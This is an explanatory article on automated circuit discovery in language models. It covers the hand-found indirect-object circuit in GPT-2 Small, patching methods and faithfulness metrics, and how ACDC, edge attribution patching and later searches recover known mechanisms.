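# Automated circuit discovery and the re-finding of known mechanisms in new models

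## Circuits, patching and the hand-found circuit for indirect objects

Automated circuit discovery is a group of methods that search a trained neural network for a circuit, a small subgraph of parts and connections that reproduces most of the network's behaviour on one task. The methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, the field of AI research that tries to explain what a network does by working out what its internal parts compute. Researchers traced the first circuits in language models by hand, with a lot of inspection and guesswork, and later wrote programs to do part of the tracing. These programs can find already known circuits at least some of the time. How much of the manual work carries over to a new model depends on whether the programs also find the same mechanisms in models that nobody has analysed by hand.

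The usual benchmark for automated circuit discovery is a circuit in GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Wang, Variengien and colleagues traced the circuit by hand in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). It performs indirect object identification (IOI): after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". GPT-2 Small is tiny by present standards, but researchers still use the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) returns to it, partly because the model gets some of the prompts wrong.

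### A transformer as a graph

GPT-2 Small is a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a score called a logit for every token that could come next. A higher logit means a higher probability. The model has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP block (a multilayer perceptron, which is a small neural network). Attention heads move information between token positions, and MLP blocks transform the information at each position separately. The 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks are the model's components, and they are the usual nodes of a circuit.

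The residual stream, a running sum at each token position, connects the model's components. It starts as a vector that represents the token and its place in the text. Every component reads the current sum and adds its own output to it. A head in layer 9 can therefore read what a head in layer 2 wrote, so the graph needs an edge between them even though six layers lie in between. This is why even a small model has so many edges. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) searched a graph of GPT-2 Small with about 32,000 edges.

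Each head compares a query computed at the current position with keys at that position and every earlier one to determine how much attention each position gets. It then copies a transformed version of the information at the attended positions, called the value, into the residual stream at the current position. These two steps are separable, so an earlier component can influence a later head by changing either where it attends or what it copies, a distinction the IOI circuit depends on.

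### Patching, and how to score it

Researchers use activation patching to find out which components matter for a task. They run the model on a clean prompt, which elicits the behaviour, and on a corrupted prompt, a near copy in which the right answer changes or disappears, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". They then replace a component's output in one run with its saved output from the other, and measure how much the model's answer changes.

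Patching can reveal different components depending on which run receives the pasted values. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish noising from denoising. Noising puts corrupted values into the clean run and reveals the components that the behaviour needs. Denoising puts clean values into the corrupted run and reveals the components that suffice to restore the behaviour. If either of two heads can do a job alone, noising one of them changes nothing, because the other still does the job, and a researcher could wrongly rule out both. Denoising each head in turn would find both, but it would miss two heads that the job needs together.

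The choice of corrupted prompt also affects what patching finds, because patching can only trace what differs between the two prompts. If "Alice" replaces the second "John", no name repeats any more, and patching can reveal the components that depend on the repetition. If "Mary" replaces it, the right answer changes to "John" but a name still repeats, so patching can't trace components that respond only to the fact that some name repeats. Two searches on the same model can therefore find different components if they use different corrupted prompts.

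Ordinary patching can't isolate a single connection, because changing one head affects everything after it. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to solve this problem. To test the edge from one head to a later one, they rerun the clean prompt with the earlier head's output taken from the corrupted prompt and all other heads frozen at their clean values, and record the input the later head would receive. In a final run, they restore the earlier head, give the later head the recorded input, and let the rest of the model compute as normal. Any change in the answer must have travelled along that connection or through the MLP blocks between the two heads, which the method doesn't freeze.

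The common metric for IOI is the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Wang and colleagues measured an average of 3.56 in GPT-2 Small across 100,000 prompts. A logit difference is the logarithm of the ratio of the two names' probabilities, so on a prompt with that score the model gives "Mary" about 35 times the probability of "John". *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) recommends the metric because it cancels out the effect of components that raise both names equally, and *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) adds that it can detect components that work against the right answer.

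The main alternative is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the model's whole probability distribution before and after patching. It is the sum, over all possible next tokens, of each token's original probability times the logarithm of the ratio of its original probability to its new one, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. If patching moves probability from both names, in equal proportion, to "the", the KL divergence rises but the logit difference doesn't change.

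GPT-2 Small's measured performance on the task depends on the scoring method. Wang and colleagues found that the model gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* reports an accuracy of about 80%, probably because its scoring also requires the right name to be more probable than every other token.

A candidate circuit's faithfulness measures how closely the circuit matches the full model when everything outside the circuit is corrupted. Suppose that on one prompt the full model has a logit difference of 4, the fully corrupted model has 1, and the circuit alone has 3. Wang and colleagues' formula compares only the circuit and the full model, so the circuit falls short by 1 in 4 and is 75% faithful. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, measure from the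 corrupted baseline instead. Corruption removes 3 points and the circuit recovers 2 of them, so it explains 67%.

The order of averaging can matter far more. Suppose the circuit scores 2 on one such prompt and 6 on another. Its average is 4, so Wang and colleagues' formula gives 100%. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues instead average the size of the errors, which is 2 points on both prompts, and get 33%. Faithfulness figures from different papers are therefore hard to compare without checking the formula.

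### How GPT-2 Small picks "Mary"

A simple way to solve the task is to find the names in the sentence, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the other. Wang and colleagues found that 26 of the 144 heads do roughly this, and sorted them into seven classes. They worked backwards from the output, using path patching to find the heads that affect the answer directly, then the heads that affect those, and so on. The table gives the result in order of computation and names each head by its layer and its number in that layer, both counted from zero.

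| Class | Heads | Active at | Attends mainly to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | second "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" | "Mary" |
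| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | final "to" | varies |

At "went" in "When Mary and John went to the store", the previous-token heads attend one step back to the first "John" and record that it came just before. At the second "John", the duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and signal that the name has already occurred, and where.

The induction heads get the same information indirectly. They normally continue a repeated pattern. When a token A, earlier followed by B, appears again, the head attends to B and raises B's score. It can find B because a previous-token head has marked B as the token that follows A. In the IOI sentence, the induction heads therefore attend from the second "John" to "went", but the circuit uses their output as a pointer to the position of the first "John". Wang and colleagues did not establish exactly how this works.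 The textbook account of induction is also rather incomplete. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested a minimal version of it in a two-layer attention-only model, where the connections in that version explained 28% of the effect. A first round of refinements raised this to 49%.

The next heads in the circuit are the S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject, "John". They are active at the final "to", where the model must produce its answer. They attend to the second "John", read the information that the duplicate-token and induction heads wrote there, and write it into the residual stream, where it influences the name movers' queries.

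The name movers then attend to a name and copy it to the output. They copy almost any name they attend to. For all three heads, the input name was among the five top-scoring output tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. On their own, the name movers would show little preference between the two names. The S-inhibition heads shift the name movers' attention away from "John", leaving "Mary" to be copied.

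The four S-inhibition heads mainly change where the name movers attend, rather than directly lowering the logit for "John" at the output. When Wang and colleagues corrupted only the connection from these heads to the name movers' queries, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". In another experiment, they replaced the four heads' output with output from altered prompts, which let them separate a signal for the identity of the repeated name from one for its position. With both signals intact, the logit difference was 3.55. Reversing the identity signal lowered it to 1.77 and reversing the position signal lowered it to −0.99, so position evidently matters more. With both reversed, it was −3.16, and the name movers attended to "John" and copied that name just as reliably as they had copied "Mary".

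Two classes of heads complicate this account, the negative name movers and the backup name movers. Negative name movers attend to names as the name movers do, but lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedging helps the model avoid high loss when it is wrong. They found the backup name movers by accident, when they disabled all three name movers and the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads had taken over the copying. The backup class is loose. It contains the eight otherwise unassigned heads whose effect after the knockout passed a 2% threshold, and only four of them behave much like name movers. The backups can mislead any search that removes one part at a time, since they make the regular name movers look less important than they are.

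When the attention heads outside the circuit are replaced by their average values from prompts with three unrelated names, the 26 heads in the circuit reach a logit difference of about 3.10 out of 3.56, a faithfulness of 87%. That is a good score, though the circuit failed the hardest of Wang and colleagues' own tests. The score also depends on their choice to leave the MLP blocks out of the search and let them all run as normal. Disabling any single block after the first did little harm, but disabling all of them after the first drove the logit difference to −1.1, meaning the model preferred "John". An automated search that covers both heads and MLP blocks may well return components that the hand-found circuit leaves out.

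### Which steps a program can take over

Conmy and colleagues looked at how researchers had found the IOI circuit and a handful of others, and described a common three-step procedure. First, researchers choose a behaviour, a set of prompts that elicits it, and a metric that measures it. Second, they choose how finely to divide the model into a graph, whose nodes might be heads and MLP blocks, single neurons, or each head at each token position. Finally, they patch repeatedly until only the parts that the behaviour needs remain.

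Automation covers the third step. ACDC, Conmy and colleagues' algorithm, tests edges one at a time and drops those with little effect; other methods estimate the same effects faster. A person still supplies the prompts, the metric and the graph, all of which can change the result, and then has to work out what the surviving parts do. These searches return a head's index, such as 9.9, and labelling that head a "name mover" takes further experiments like the copying test above. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, still describe this work as demanding significant manual effort.

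The IOI circuit is a poor test of whether a language model can label circuit components, because a model that has read about the circuit may supply the right labels without analysing anything. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answer in which GPT-5 lists the circuit's main classes of heads and their roles. The answer credits the circuit to Anthropic (it came from Redwood Research and UC Berkeley) and describes the S-inhibition heads as suppressing the subject's logit, which obscures their effect on attention.

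### What "the same mechanism" can mean

Researchers hoped that findings would carry over from one network to another before the IOI circuit was found. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied image classifiers and proposed that similar features and circuits form across models and tasks, which they called universality. Features, in their sense, are directions in a layer's activity, often single neurons, that respond to something recognisable. Their evidence was that detectors for curves, and for boundaries between fine and coarse texture, appeared in four image networks with different architectures. They called this evidence anecdotal and the claim speculative. If universality holds in a strong form, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features and look for its entries in each new model. If it is mostly false, they would have to concentrate on a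 few important models and, as Olah and colleagues put it, "hope they stop changing every year".

Testing the hypothesis requires deciding what counts as similar. There are at least four possible criteria, and Trott (2025) distinguishes several of them in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*.

The narrowest standard for re-finding a mechanism is that the same head does the same job, as when head 9.9 moves names in both models. There is no reason to expect this in separately trained models, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Layers do have a meaningful order, so it is reasonable to ask whether name movers always sit late in the network. Trott measured attention to the preceding token, the defining pattern of previous-token heads, in nine training runs of each of four small Pythia models. Strong attention of this kind emerged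 after about 2 billion tokens across the runs, while the location of the heads varied considerably more than the timing. He measured only attention and did not patch the heads, so their causal role remains open.

Heads have the same functional role if they do the same thing, wherever they are in the model. For example, any head that attends from the end of the sentence to a name and copies that name to the output counts as a name mover. For Trott, a claim of sameness must at least meet this standard. A list of edges is not enough to establish it, because somebody has to test what the heads do.

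Two circuits have the same connections if parts with matching roles also feed into one another in matching ways. A second model could share some roles with the first, such as name movers and heads that register the repeated name, but connect them differently because it lacks an S-inhibition step that acts on the name movers' queries.

In the most abstract sense, two models share a mechanism if they use the same algorithm. Both may drop the repeated name and output the other, but with different numbers of attention heads in different arrangements, or conceivably with no attention heads at all. Sun and Toneva call two algorithms equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. Their test case shows that equal performance doesn't prove equivalence. They coded six procedures for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once, four based on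 sorting and two on counting. They then made 100 variants of each, all at least 96% accurate. On a scale where 1 means that two models can't be told apart by their internal representations, the sorting procedures averaged 0.43 among themselves and 0.01 against the counting ones. Sun and Toneva also cite earlier work that found that one circuit can fit several algorithms and one algorithm can fit several circuits.

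## ACDC on GPT-2 Small

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery) on models whose circuits people had already traced. The user supplies the graph, the prompts, the metric and a threshold, τ, for how much damage a single deletion may do.

### The algorithm

The search runs as follows.

1. Take the full graph as the current circuit and sort its nodes from the output back to the input.
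2. Go to the first node and list the edges that enter it.
3. Remove one of these edges on trial. The node still reads a value along the edge, but the value now comes from the corrupted prompt.
4. Run the model and compute the KL divergence between the full model's output and the trial circuit's output, averaged over the prompts. If this is higher than the current circuit's KL divergence by less than τ, delete the edge for good. Otherwise put it back.
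5. Do the same for the node's other incoming edges, then for the next node, until none are left.

The test in step 4 is D(G‖H′) − D(G‖H) < τ, where D is the KL divergence, G is the full model, H is the current circuit, and H′ is the current circuit without the edge being tested.

ACDC compares each trial deletion with the current circuit, which may already have lost thousands of edges. Suppose τ is 0.05 and the current circuit has a KL divergence of 0.20. A deletion that raises the divergence to 0.23 passes, and the next one may then raise it to just under 0.28. The threshold limits the damage from each deletion but not the total, so a run can end with a poor circuit even though every deletion passed. The search is also greedy, meaning it never reconsiders a deleted edge.

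ACDC saves time by working backwards from the output, because once a head has lost all its outgoing edges, it can't affect the answer and the edges into it don't need testing. Conmy and colleagues' main IOI run took 8 minutes on one A100 GPU. It used 50 prompts from a single template and a simplified graph that did not separate each head's query, key and value. On the finer graph, runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours.

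### Two heads that do the same job

A greedy search handles redundancy poorly. Suppose heads A and B send the same signal to a later head, and either signal is enough. The KL divergence is 0 if at least one of the two edges is intact and 0.90 if both are removed, and τ is again 0.05. If ACDC tests A's edge first, it removes that edge, because B still supplies the signal and the KL divergence stays at 0. It then keeps B's edge, because removing it would raise the KL divergence to 0.90. If ACDC tests B's edge first, it keeps A's edge instead. Both circuits reproduce the behaviour perfectly, but neither shows that the model has two ways of producing it.

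By default, ACDC tests later layers before earlier ones and, within a layer, higher-numbered heads before lower-numbered ones. If two heads in the same layer are redundant, it therefore removes the higher-numbered one and keeps the other. Since the numbering is arbitrary, two separately trained models with the same redundancy could yield circuits that appear to use different heads. On an induction task in a small two-layer model, Conmy and colleagues got better circuits when they tested the heads from low to high instead.

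Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe circuits in terms of logic gates. An OR gate needs only one of its inputs, an AND gate needs all of them, and an ADDER gate sums them, so losing any one does some harm. Noising, the kind of patching that ACDC uses, misses inputs to OR gates, while denoising misses inputs to AND gates. Both recover ADDER gates. Chen and colleagues therefore use both methods and compare the resulting circuits to tell the gates apart. In the models they examined, OR gates typically joined backup paths for the same function.

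The name movers in GPT-2 Small are a real example, though their backups mostly compensate only after the main heads fail. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the IOI behaviour the model lost when they corrupted the name movers or the backups. The name movers scored 0.14 and the backups 0.74, so the backups seemed to matter more. They then repeated the measurement while holding samples of later heads at their clean values, so that those heads couldn't compensate. The name movers now scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

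### Scoring the search against earlier work

Conmy and colleagues scored ACDC as a classifier that decides whether each edge belongs to the circuit, and checked its decisions against the hand-found circuit. The true positive rate is the share of the hand-found circuit's edges that the search returns, and the false positive rate is the share of all other edges that it returns. Lowering the threshold keeps more edges and raises both rates. Plotting one rate against the other over a range of thresholds gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it is 1 for a perfect search and about 0.5 for random guessing. They joined the points on the curve pessimistically, so a search with few good points can score well below 0.5.

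The measure is lenient towards wrong edges because their reference for IOI contains only 1,041 of roughly 32,000 edges. A search that returned all 1,041 and as many wrong ones would have a false positive rate of only about 3%, although half its circuit would be wrong. The reference is also rather rough. Conmy and colleagues built it from Wang and colleagues' diagram. Wherever the diagram linked two classes of heads, they connected every head in one class to every head in the other. They warn that such references probably contain unnecessary edges and lack some important ones.

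Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC with two older methods, which they adapted. Subnetwork Probing (SP) uses gradient descent to learn a mask over the model's components. Each component gets a weight that blends its clean and corrupted outputs, and training favors masks that match the full model while keeping few components. After training, SP rounds every weight to 0 or 1. Head Importance Score for Pruning (HISP) scores components without training a mask. It multiplies the difference between a component's clean and corrupted outputs by the gradient of the metric with respect to that output, then keeps the components with the highest scores. Both methods select components rather than edges, so the researchers counted all the edges between the selected components.

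The table gives the areas for edges. In the Greater-Than task, GPT-2 Small must continue "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. In the docstring task, a four-layer model without MLP blocks must name the next argument in a Python function's documentation. The last two tasks use tiny transformers that the tracr compiler builds from programs, so their circuits are known exactly. One computes the proportion of x's so far in a list, and the other reverses a list. In the metric column, "Task" means the measure that suits the task, such as the logit difference for IOI.

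| Task | Metric | Patched-in values | ACDC | SP | HISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | KL | corrupted | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 |
| IOI | task | corrupted | 0.589 | 0.707 | 0.836 |
| Greater-Than | KL | corrupted | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.693 |
| Greater-Than | task | corrupted | 0.461 | 0.812 | 0.706 |
| Docstring | KL | corrupted | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.805 |
| Docstring | task | corrupted | 0.972 | 0.942 | 0.821 |
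| tracr, proportion | task | corrupted | 0.679 | 0.525 | 0.679 |
| tracr, proportion | task | zero | 1.000 | 0.829 | 0.679 |
| tracr, reverse | task | corrupted | 0.200 | 0.193 | 0.577 |
| tracr, reverse | task | zero | 1.000 | 0.801 | 0.577 |

With KL divergence and corrupted values, ACDC ranks first on all three language tasks. It still ranks first on all three when the score counts components, which is fairer to SP and HISP. On IOI, for example, the areas under the curve for components are 0.880 for ACDC, 0.842 for SP and 0.668 for HISP.

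### What ACDC recovered

The best-known result is for Greater-Than. ACDC selected 68 of GPT-2 Small's roughly 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. The circuit contained all five types of component from the manual analysis, including the late MLP blocks that raise the scores of later years, but it had far fewer edges than the reference circuit's 262. It also depended on a well-chosen threshold. Other thresholds did much worse, and with the task metric used in this run, ACDC's area under the ROC curve across all thresholds was only 0.461.

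For IOI, a run with τ = 0.0575 returned nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified. They form a three-step chain that is sufficient for the task. They include name movers and S-inhibition heads, but several other classes are absent. Conmy and colleagues contradict themselves about the previous-token heads, counting them among the nine in one passage of their appendix and listing them as missing in another.

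The negative name movers, which lower the score of the name they attend to, were harder to find. When ACDC used the logit difference, it missed them at every threshold. Removing such a head improves the logit difference, so ACDC always deletes it. KL divergence can detect the removal, because the output moves away from the full model's, but the change is small. Conmy and colleagues had to lower τ to about 0.004 before ACDC kept these heads. The resulting circuit had 443 edges and included several heads that Wang and colleagues had not reported, such as 9.2 and 11.11. Those could be false alarms or real parts that the manual analysis overlooked, and scoring the circuit against the reference can't distinguish between the two.

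The docstring task shows that a circuit can score well against the reference and still fail at the task. At one threshold, ACDC returned 34 edges that closely resembled the 37 in the reference. It also included a head that the original researchers had added to their circuit later, and showed where that head connects. But while the full model's average logit difference was 0.48, ACDC's circuit scored −1.7 and the reference −1.6, so both favoured a wrong argument name. The original researchers had proposed their edges without testing them because they lacked the software to do so. When Conmy and colleagues lowered the threshold, ACDC returned 258 edges with a logit difference of 0.58, but that circuit looks much less like the reference.

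ACDC has also been useful on a task whose circuit was not already known. Conmy and colleagues describe a project by Mathwin and others on how GPT-2 Small continues "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't" with "he". ACDC searched a graph that separated the token positions and found a path through the word "is", where an MLP block in the middle of the network had more incoming edges than any other node. Mathwin and colleagues then checked by hand where the attention heads attend in a normal run and patched some of the intermediate steps.

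### Dependence on the settings

On IOI, changing the metric from KL divergence to logit difference lowers ACDC's area from 0.869 to 0.589. One reason is that a circuit can score higher than the model it is supposed to explain. Some small circuits reached a logit difference above 15, several times the full model's. Requiring the circuit to match the model's logit difference didn't help much. During one run of an early version, the logit difference swung between 1.5 and 5.0, and whether an edge survived depended on whether the circuit was scoring above or below the model.

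The patched-in values matter just as much, and the best choice depends on the task. On both tracr models, ACDC recovered the circuit perfectly at any threshold above zero when it replaced activations with zeros. With values from corrupted inputs it did poorly, and on list reversal it fell well behind HISP, although Conmy and colleagues claim in the main text that ACDC did better there. They also had to scramble the position information in the corrupted inputs, because ACDC otherwise missed every component that depends only on position. For IOI, zeros are the worse choice. With KL divergence as the metric, they lower the area from 0.869 to 0.539.

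A researcher who already knows the circuit can try several settings and see which one recovers it. On a new model there is no known circuit to check against, so the researcher has to reuse settings that worked before, and these results give little reason to expect those settings to work again.

### A control with scrambled weights

With thousands of edges to choose from, a search might also find a subset that imitates the behaviour only by chance. Conmy and colleagues tested for this with "reset networks". They shuffled the weights that produce each layer's queries, keys and values, along with the biases of the MLP blocks. This destroys what the model has learned but leaves general properties, such as the average size of the activations, mostly intact. They ran each search on the scrambled model and measured how closely the resulting circuits could match the original model's output.

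On the induction task, all three methods came much closer to the original output when they searched the trained model than when they searched a scrambled one, so their results depend on what the model has learned. HISP and SP could still make some progress on the scrambled model when they patched in zeros, and SP could to some extent with corrupted values. ACDC was less prone to this. The control makes it less likely that ACDC's circuits are artifacts of the search, but a search can pass it and still return only one of two redundant heads.

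### Later searches

Much later work tried to make the search faster. The most widely used shortcuts estimate every edge's effect from gradients, but two other methods from 2024 avoid both gradients and repeated patching. O'Neill and Bui (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that compresses each head's output into a few features. They use ten prompts, five of which elicit the behaviour, and look for heads whose strongest feature on those five never appears on the other five. The whole process takes under 15 seconds on GPT-2 Small. It scored higher than ACDC in every comparison except docstring edges, but part of that lead comes from averaging ACDC's results over both metrics, including the task metric, with which ACDC performs poorly.

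Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*, made a fairer comparison with the KL version of ACDC. They split a head's output into its average over many prompts and the deviation from that average, then calculate how much the deviation affects later heads. Their search takes seconds, and its area under the ROC curve for recovering the attention heads in the IOI, Greater-Than and docstring circuits averages 97%. It finds the backup name movers, and it also finds the negative name movers because it measures the size of a head's influence and ignores the direction. O'Neill and Bui's method finds the negative heads too. But the search by Hsu and colleagues returns only heads, without the edges between them, which are part of what ACDC was built to find.

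Vaidyanathan and colleagues addressed redundancy rather than speed. Their program, JuntaLearner, scores sets of heads, starting with large sets and moving to smaller ones, so that a head and its backup can be scored together. They ran it on GPT-2 Small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. On Llama, it took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for patching every head separately. With one fixed configuration per model, it scored slightly higher on average than separate patching, 0.65 against 0.64, on a measure of how much of the behaviour disappears when the circuit is removed.

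ACDC is still in use. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) applies it to the Pythia models, partly because its results vary relatively little. The original code gave unusable scores on Pythia, so the researchers switched to another implementation. They also had to change the graph, because attention and MLP blocks in the same Pythia layer read the same input and neither can feed the other. Even with the same random seed, two runs sometimes returned slightly different circuits.

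All these methods start from scratch on each new task. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) asks whether a program can learn how to search and then reuse the skill. He trained an agent by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives rewards for good results. The agent starts with the 3,000 edges that a gradient method ranked highest. At each step it can cut up to 30 edges, cut every edge out of one component, or stop. It earns a reward for making the circuit smaller and receives a large penalty if faithfulness drops below a target.

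Khadka trained one agent on twelve tasks, four variants each of IOI, Greater-Than and docstring completion, and then applied it without further training to seven others. Earlier researchers had named components for six of these, and the agent's circuits included most or all of them, such as 7 of 7 for the gendered pronoun task and 11 of 12 for subject-verb agreement. But the count doesn't penalise extra components, and the circuits were large, at 480 to 1,175 edges. Brief extra training on each new task made them smaller.

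ACDC still found smaller circuits than the agent at a faithfulness of at least 0.9 on nine of the ten tasks in Khadka's comparison. For IOI, ACDC's circuit had 211 edges and the agent's had 1,123, but ACDC ran the model 11,918 times and the agent ran it 2,528 times. On the tenth task, naming the capital of a country, ACDC didn't reach 0.9 at any threshold Khadka tried. The agent's run count excludes roughly 600,000 runs for its initial training, and Khadka doesn't claim an overall saving.

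Khadka tested the agent only on GPT-2 Small. Its skill carried over to new tasks in that model, but whether it would carry over to another model is unknown. He considers larger models a separate challenge, because the number of possible cuts grows with the graph and the agent already needs the gradient method to reduce 32,000 edges to 3,000.

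## Edge attribution patching and its corrections

ACDC is slow because it runs the model again for every edge it tests. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) replaces those runs with an estimate called edge attribution patching (EAP), which scores every edge from three passes through the model. The estimate can be badly wrong for individual edges, and researchers have since developed several methods to correct it without giving up the speed.

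### Scoring every edge at once

Suppose an edge carries the value e_clean when the model runs on the clean prompt and e_corr when it runs on the corrupted one, and L is the metric, such as the logit difference. Patching the edge measures L(e_corr) − L(e_clean), which takes a separate run. EAP uses the gradient of L instead, which is the rate at which the metric changes when the edge's value changes slightly. If the metric kept changing at the rate it has in the clean run, then

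L(e_corr) ≈ L(e_clean) + (e_corr − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e

This is a first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates L by a straight line through its clean value. Subtracting L(e_clean) from both sides gives the estimated effect of patching:

EAP score = (e_corr − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e

HISP, an older method that Conmy and colleagues compared with ACDC, computes the same product for whole components. EAP computes it for edges, averages it over many prompt pairs, and keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores. On IOI, edges from the name movers mostly had negative scores, because corrupting them lowers the logit difference, and edges from the negative name movers mostly had positive scores. EAP can therefore keep both kinds, while ACDC with the same metric always deletes the negative name movers.

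Edge attribution patching runs the model once on the clean prompt and once on the corrupted prompt, recording every component's output to get the difference e_corr − e_clean for every edge. A backward pass, the procedure used to compute gradients in training, then gives the gradient of the metric with respect to each component's input. That input is the sum of the earlier components' outputs, so a small change along any incoming edge has the same effect as an equal change in the sum. All edges into the same input therefore share one gradient, and multiplying it by each edge's difference gives that edge's estimated effect on the metric.

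EAP needs three passes however large the graph is, whereas ACDC needs more runs as the number of edges grows. ACDC tests each edge at most once, so its runs grow roughly with the square of the number of components, not exponentially as Syed and colleagues write. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, timed EAP on one L40S GPU with 100 examples. It scored all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 Small in 1.6 seconds and all 179,749 edges of Qwen2.5-0.5B in 5.9 seconds. ACDC's main IOI run took 8 minutes, on a different GPU and with fewer prompts and a simpler graph. In Zhang and Wang's setup, measuring the faithfulness of the resulting circuits at ten sizes took 12 to 24 minutes, far longer than finding them.

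EAP can't use KL divergence, the metric that worked best for ACDC. The KL divergence between the clean run and itself is 0, its lowest possible value, so the gradient there is also zero and every edge would score 0. EAP has to use the task metrics instead.

### A poor estimate that scores well

Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC on IOI, Greater-Than and the docstring task, using the circuits found by hand as the reference. EAP had the largest area under the ROC curve on two of the tasks, and ACDC with KL divergence had the largest on the third. On IOI, only six edges with an absolute score above 0.25 were outside the reference circuit.

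EAP's scores were nevertheless poor estimates of the effects of patching. The docstring model was small enough for Syed and colleagues to patch every edge separately and compare the measured effects with EAP's scores. The two correlated weakly, with an R² of 0.27, meaning that a straight-line fit accounts for only 27% of the variation. They concluded from the slope of the fit that EAP made edges look about twice as important as they are. The worst errors they examined were for edges that start at the model's embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens and their positions. As they gradually moved the value on such an edge from clean to corrupted, the metric followed a curve that EAP's linear approximation overshot.

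A search can have a good ROC curve even if it gets the size of the edges' effects wrong, because the curve depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose two edges in the reference have true effects of 0.9 and 0.3, and one outside it has an effect of 0.01. Estimates of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.05 are all wrong and reverse the order of the first two, but they still rank both reference edges above the third, so the area under the curve is 1. Most edges matter very little for any one task, so a crude estimate may be enough to separate them from the rest. R² is also sensitive to outliers, so a few large errors can lower it a lot without changing the ranking much.

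The reference circuits also probably contain unnecessary edges, as Conmy and colleagues warned, so a perfectly accurate method would lose points for ranking those edges low. Syed and colleagues found that running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining edges gave better results on the docstring task than EAP alone, and they recommend this combination for future work.

### Averaging the gradient

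EAP can also miss an important edge if the metric's gradient is zero at the clean value. For example, suppose the metric depends only on the edge's value e, with L(e) = 2e − e², and e is 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Patching the edge takes L from 1 to 0, so the true effect is −1, which is the whole metric. But the gradient is 2 − 2e, which is 0 at the clean value, so the EAP score is (0 − 1) × 0 = 0.

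Averaging the gradient over the whole path between the two values solves the problem. In this example, the gradient falls steadily from 2 at e = 0 to 0 at e = 1, so its average is 1 and the score is (0 − 1) × 1 = −1, which is exactly right. Researchers had already used this technique, called integrated gradients, to measure which parts of an input matter to a network. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) combined it with EAP in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* and called the result EAP-IG.

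EAP-IG runs the model on blends of the clean and corrupted prompts, made by mixing the vectors that represent their words. Hanna and colleagues used five steps, from 20% clean to 100% clean, and averaged the gradient over the five runs. In the example above, the gradients at these steps would be 1.6, 1.2, 0.8, 0.4 and 0, so the score would be −0.8. In theory EAP-IG takes five times as long as EAP, though on GPT-2 Small Zhang and Wang measured 4.9 seconds for EAP-IG and 1.6 for EAP. EAP-IG can also use KL divergence, because the gradient isn't zero on the blended inputs.

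Averaging the gradient along the path gives the exact effect of a patch only when a single value changes. EAP-IG moves every edge from corrupted to clean at the same time, so the gradient for one edge depends on the values of the others. Suppose two edges a and b do the same job and the metric is a + b − ab, with both values 1 when clean and 0 when corrupted. Patching either edge alone changes nothing, but patching both lowers the metric by 1. The gradient for a is 1 − b, which averages 0.5 along the joint path, so the EAP-IG score for each edge is −0.5 even when computed exactly. The true effect of patching one edge is 0, but the score of −0.5 may be more useful because it shows that both edges contribute.

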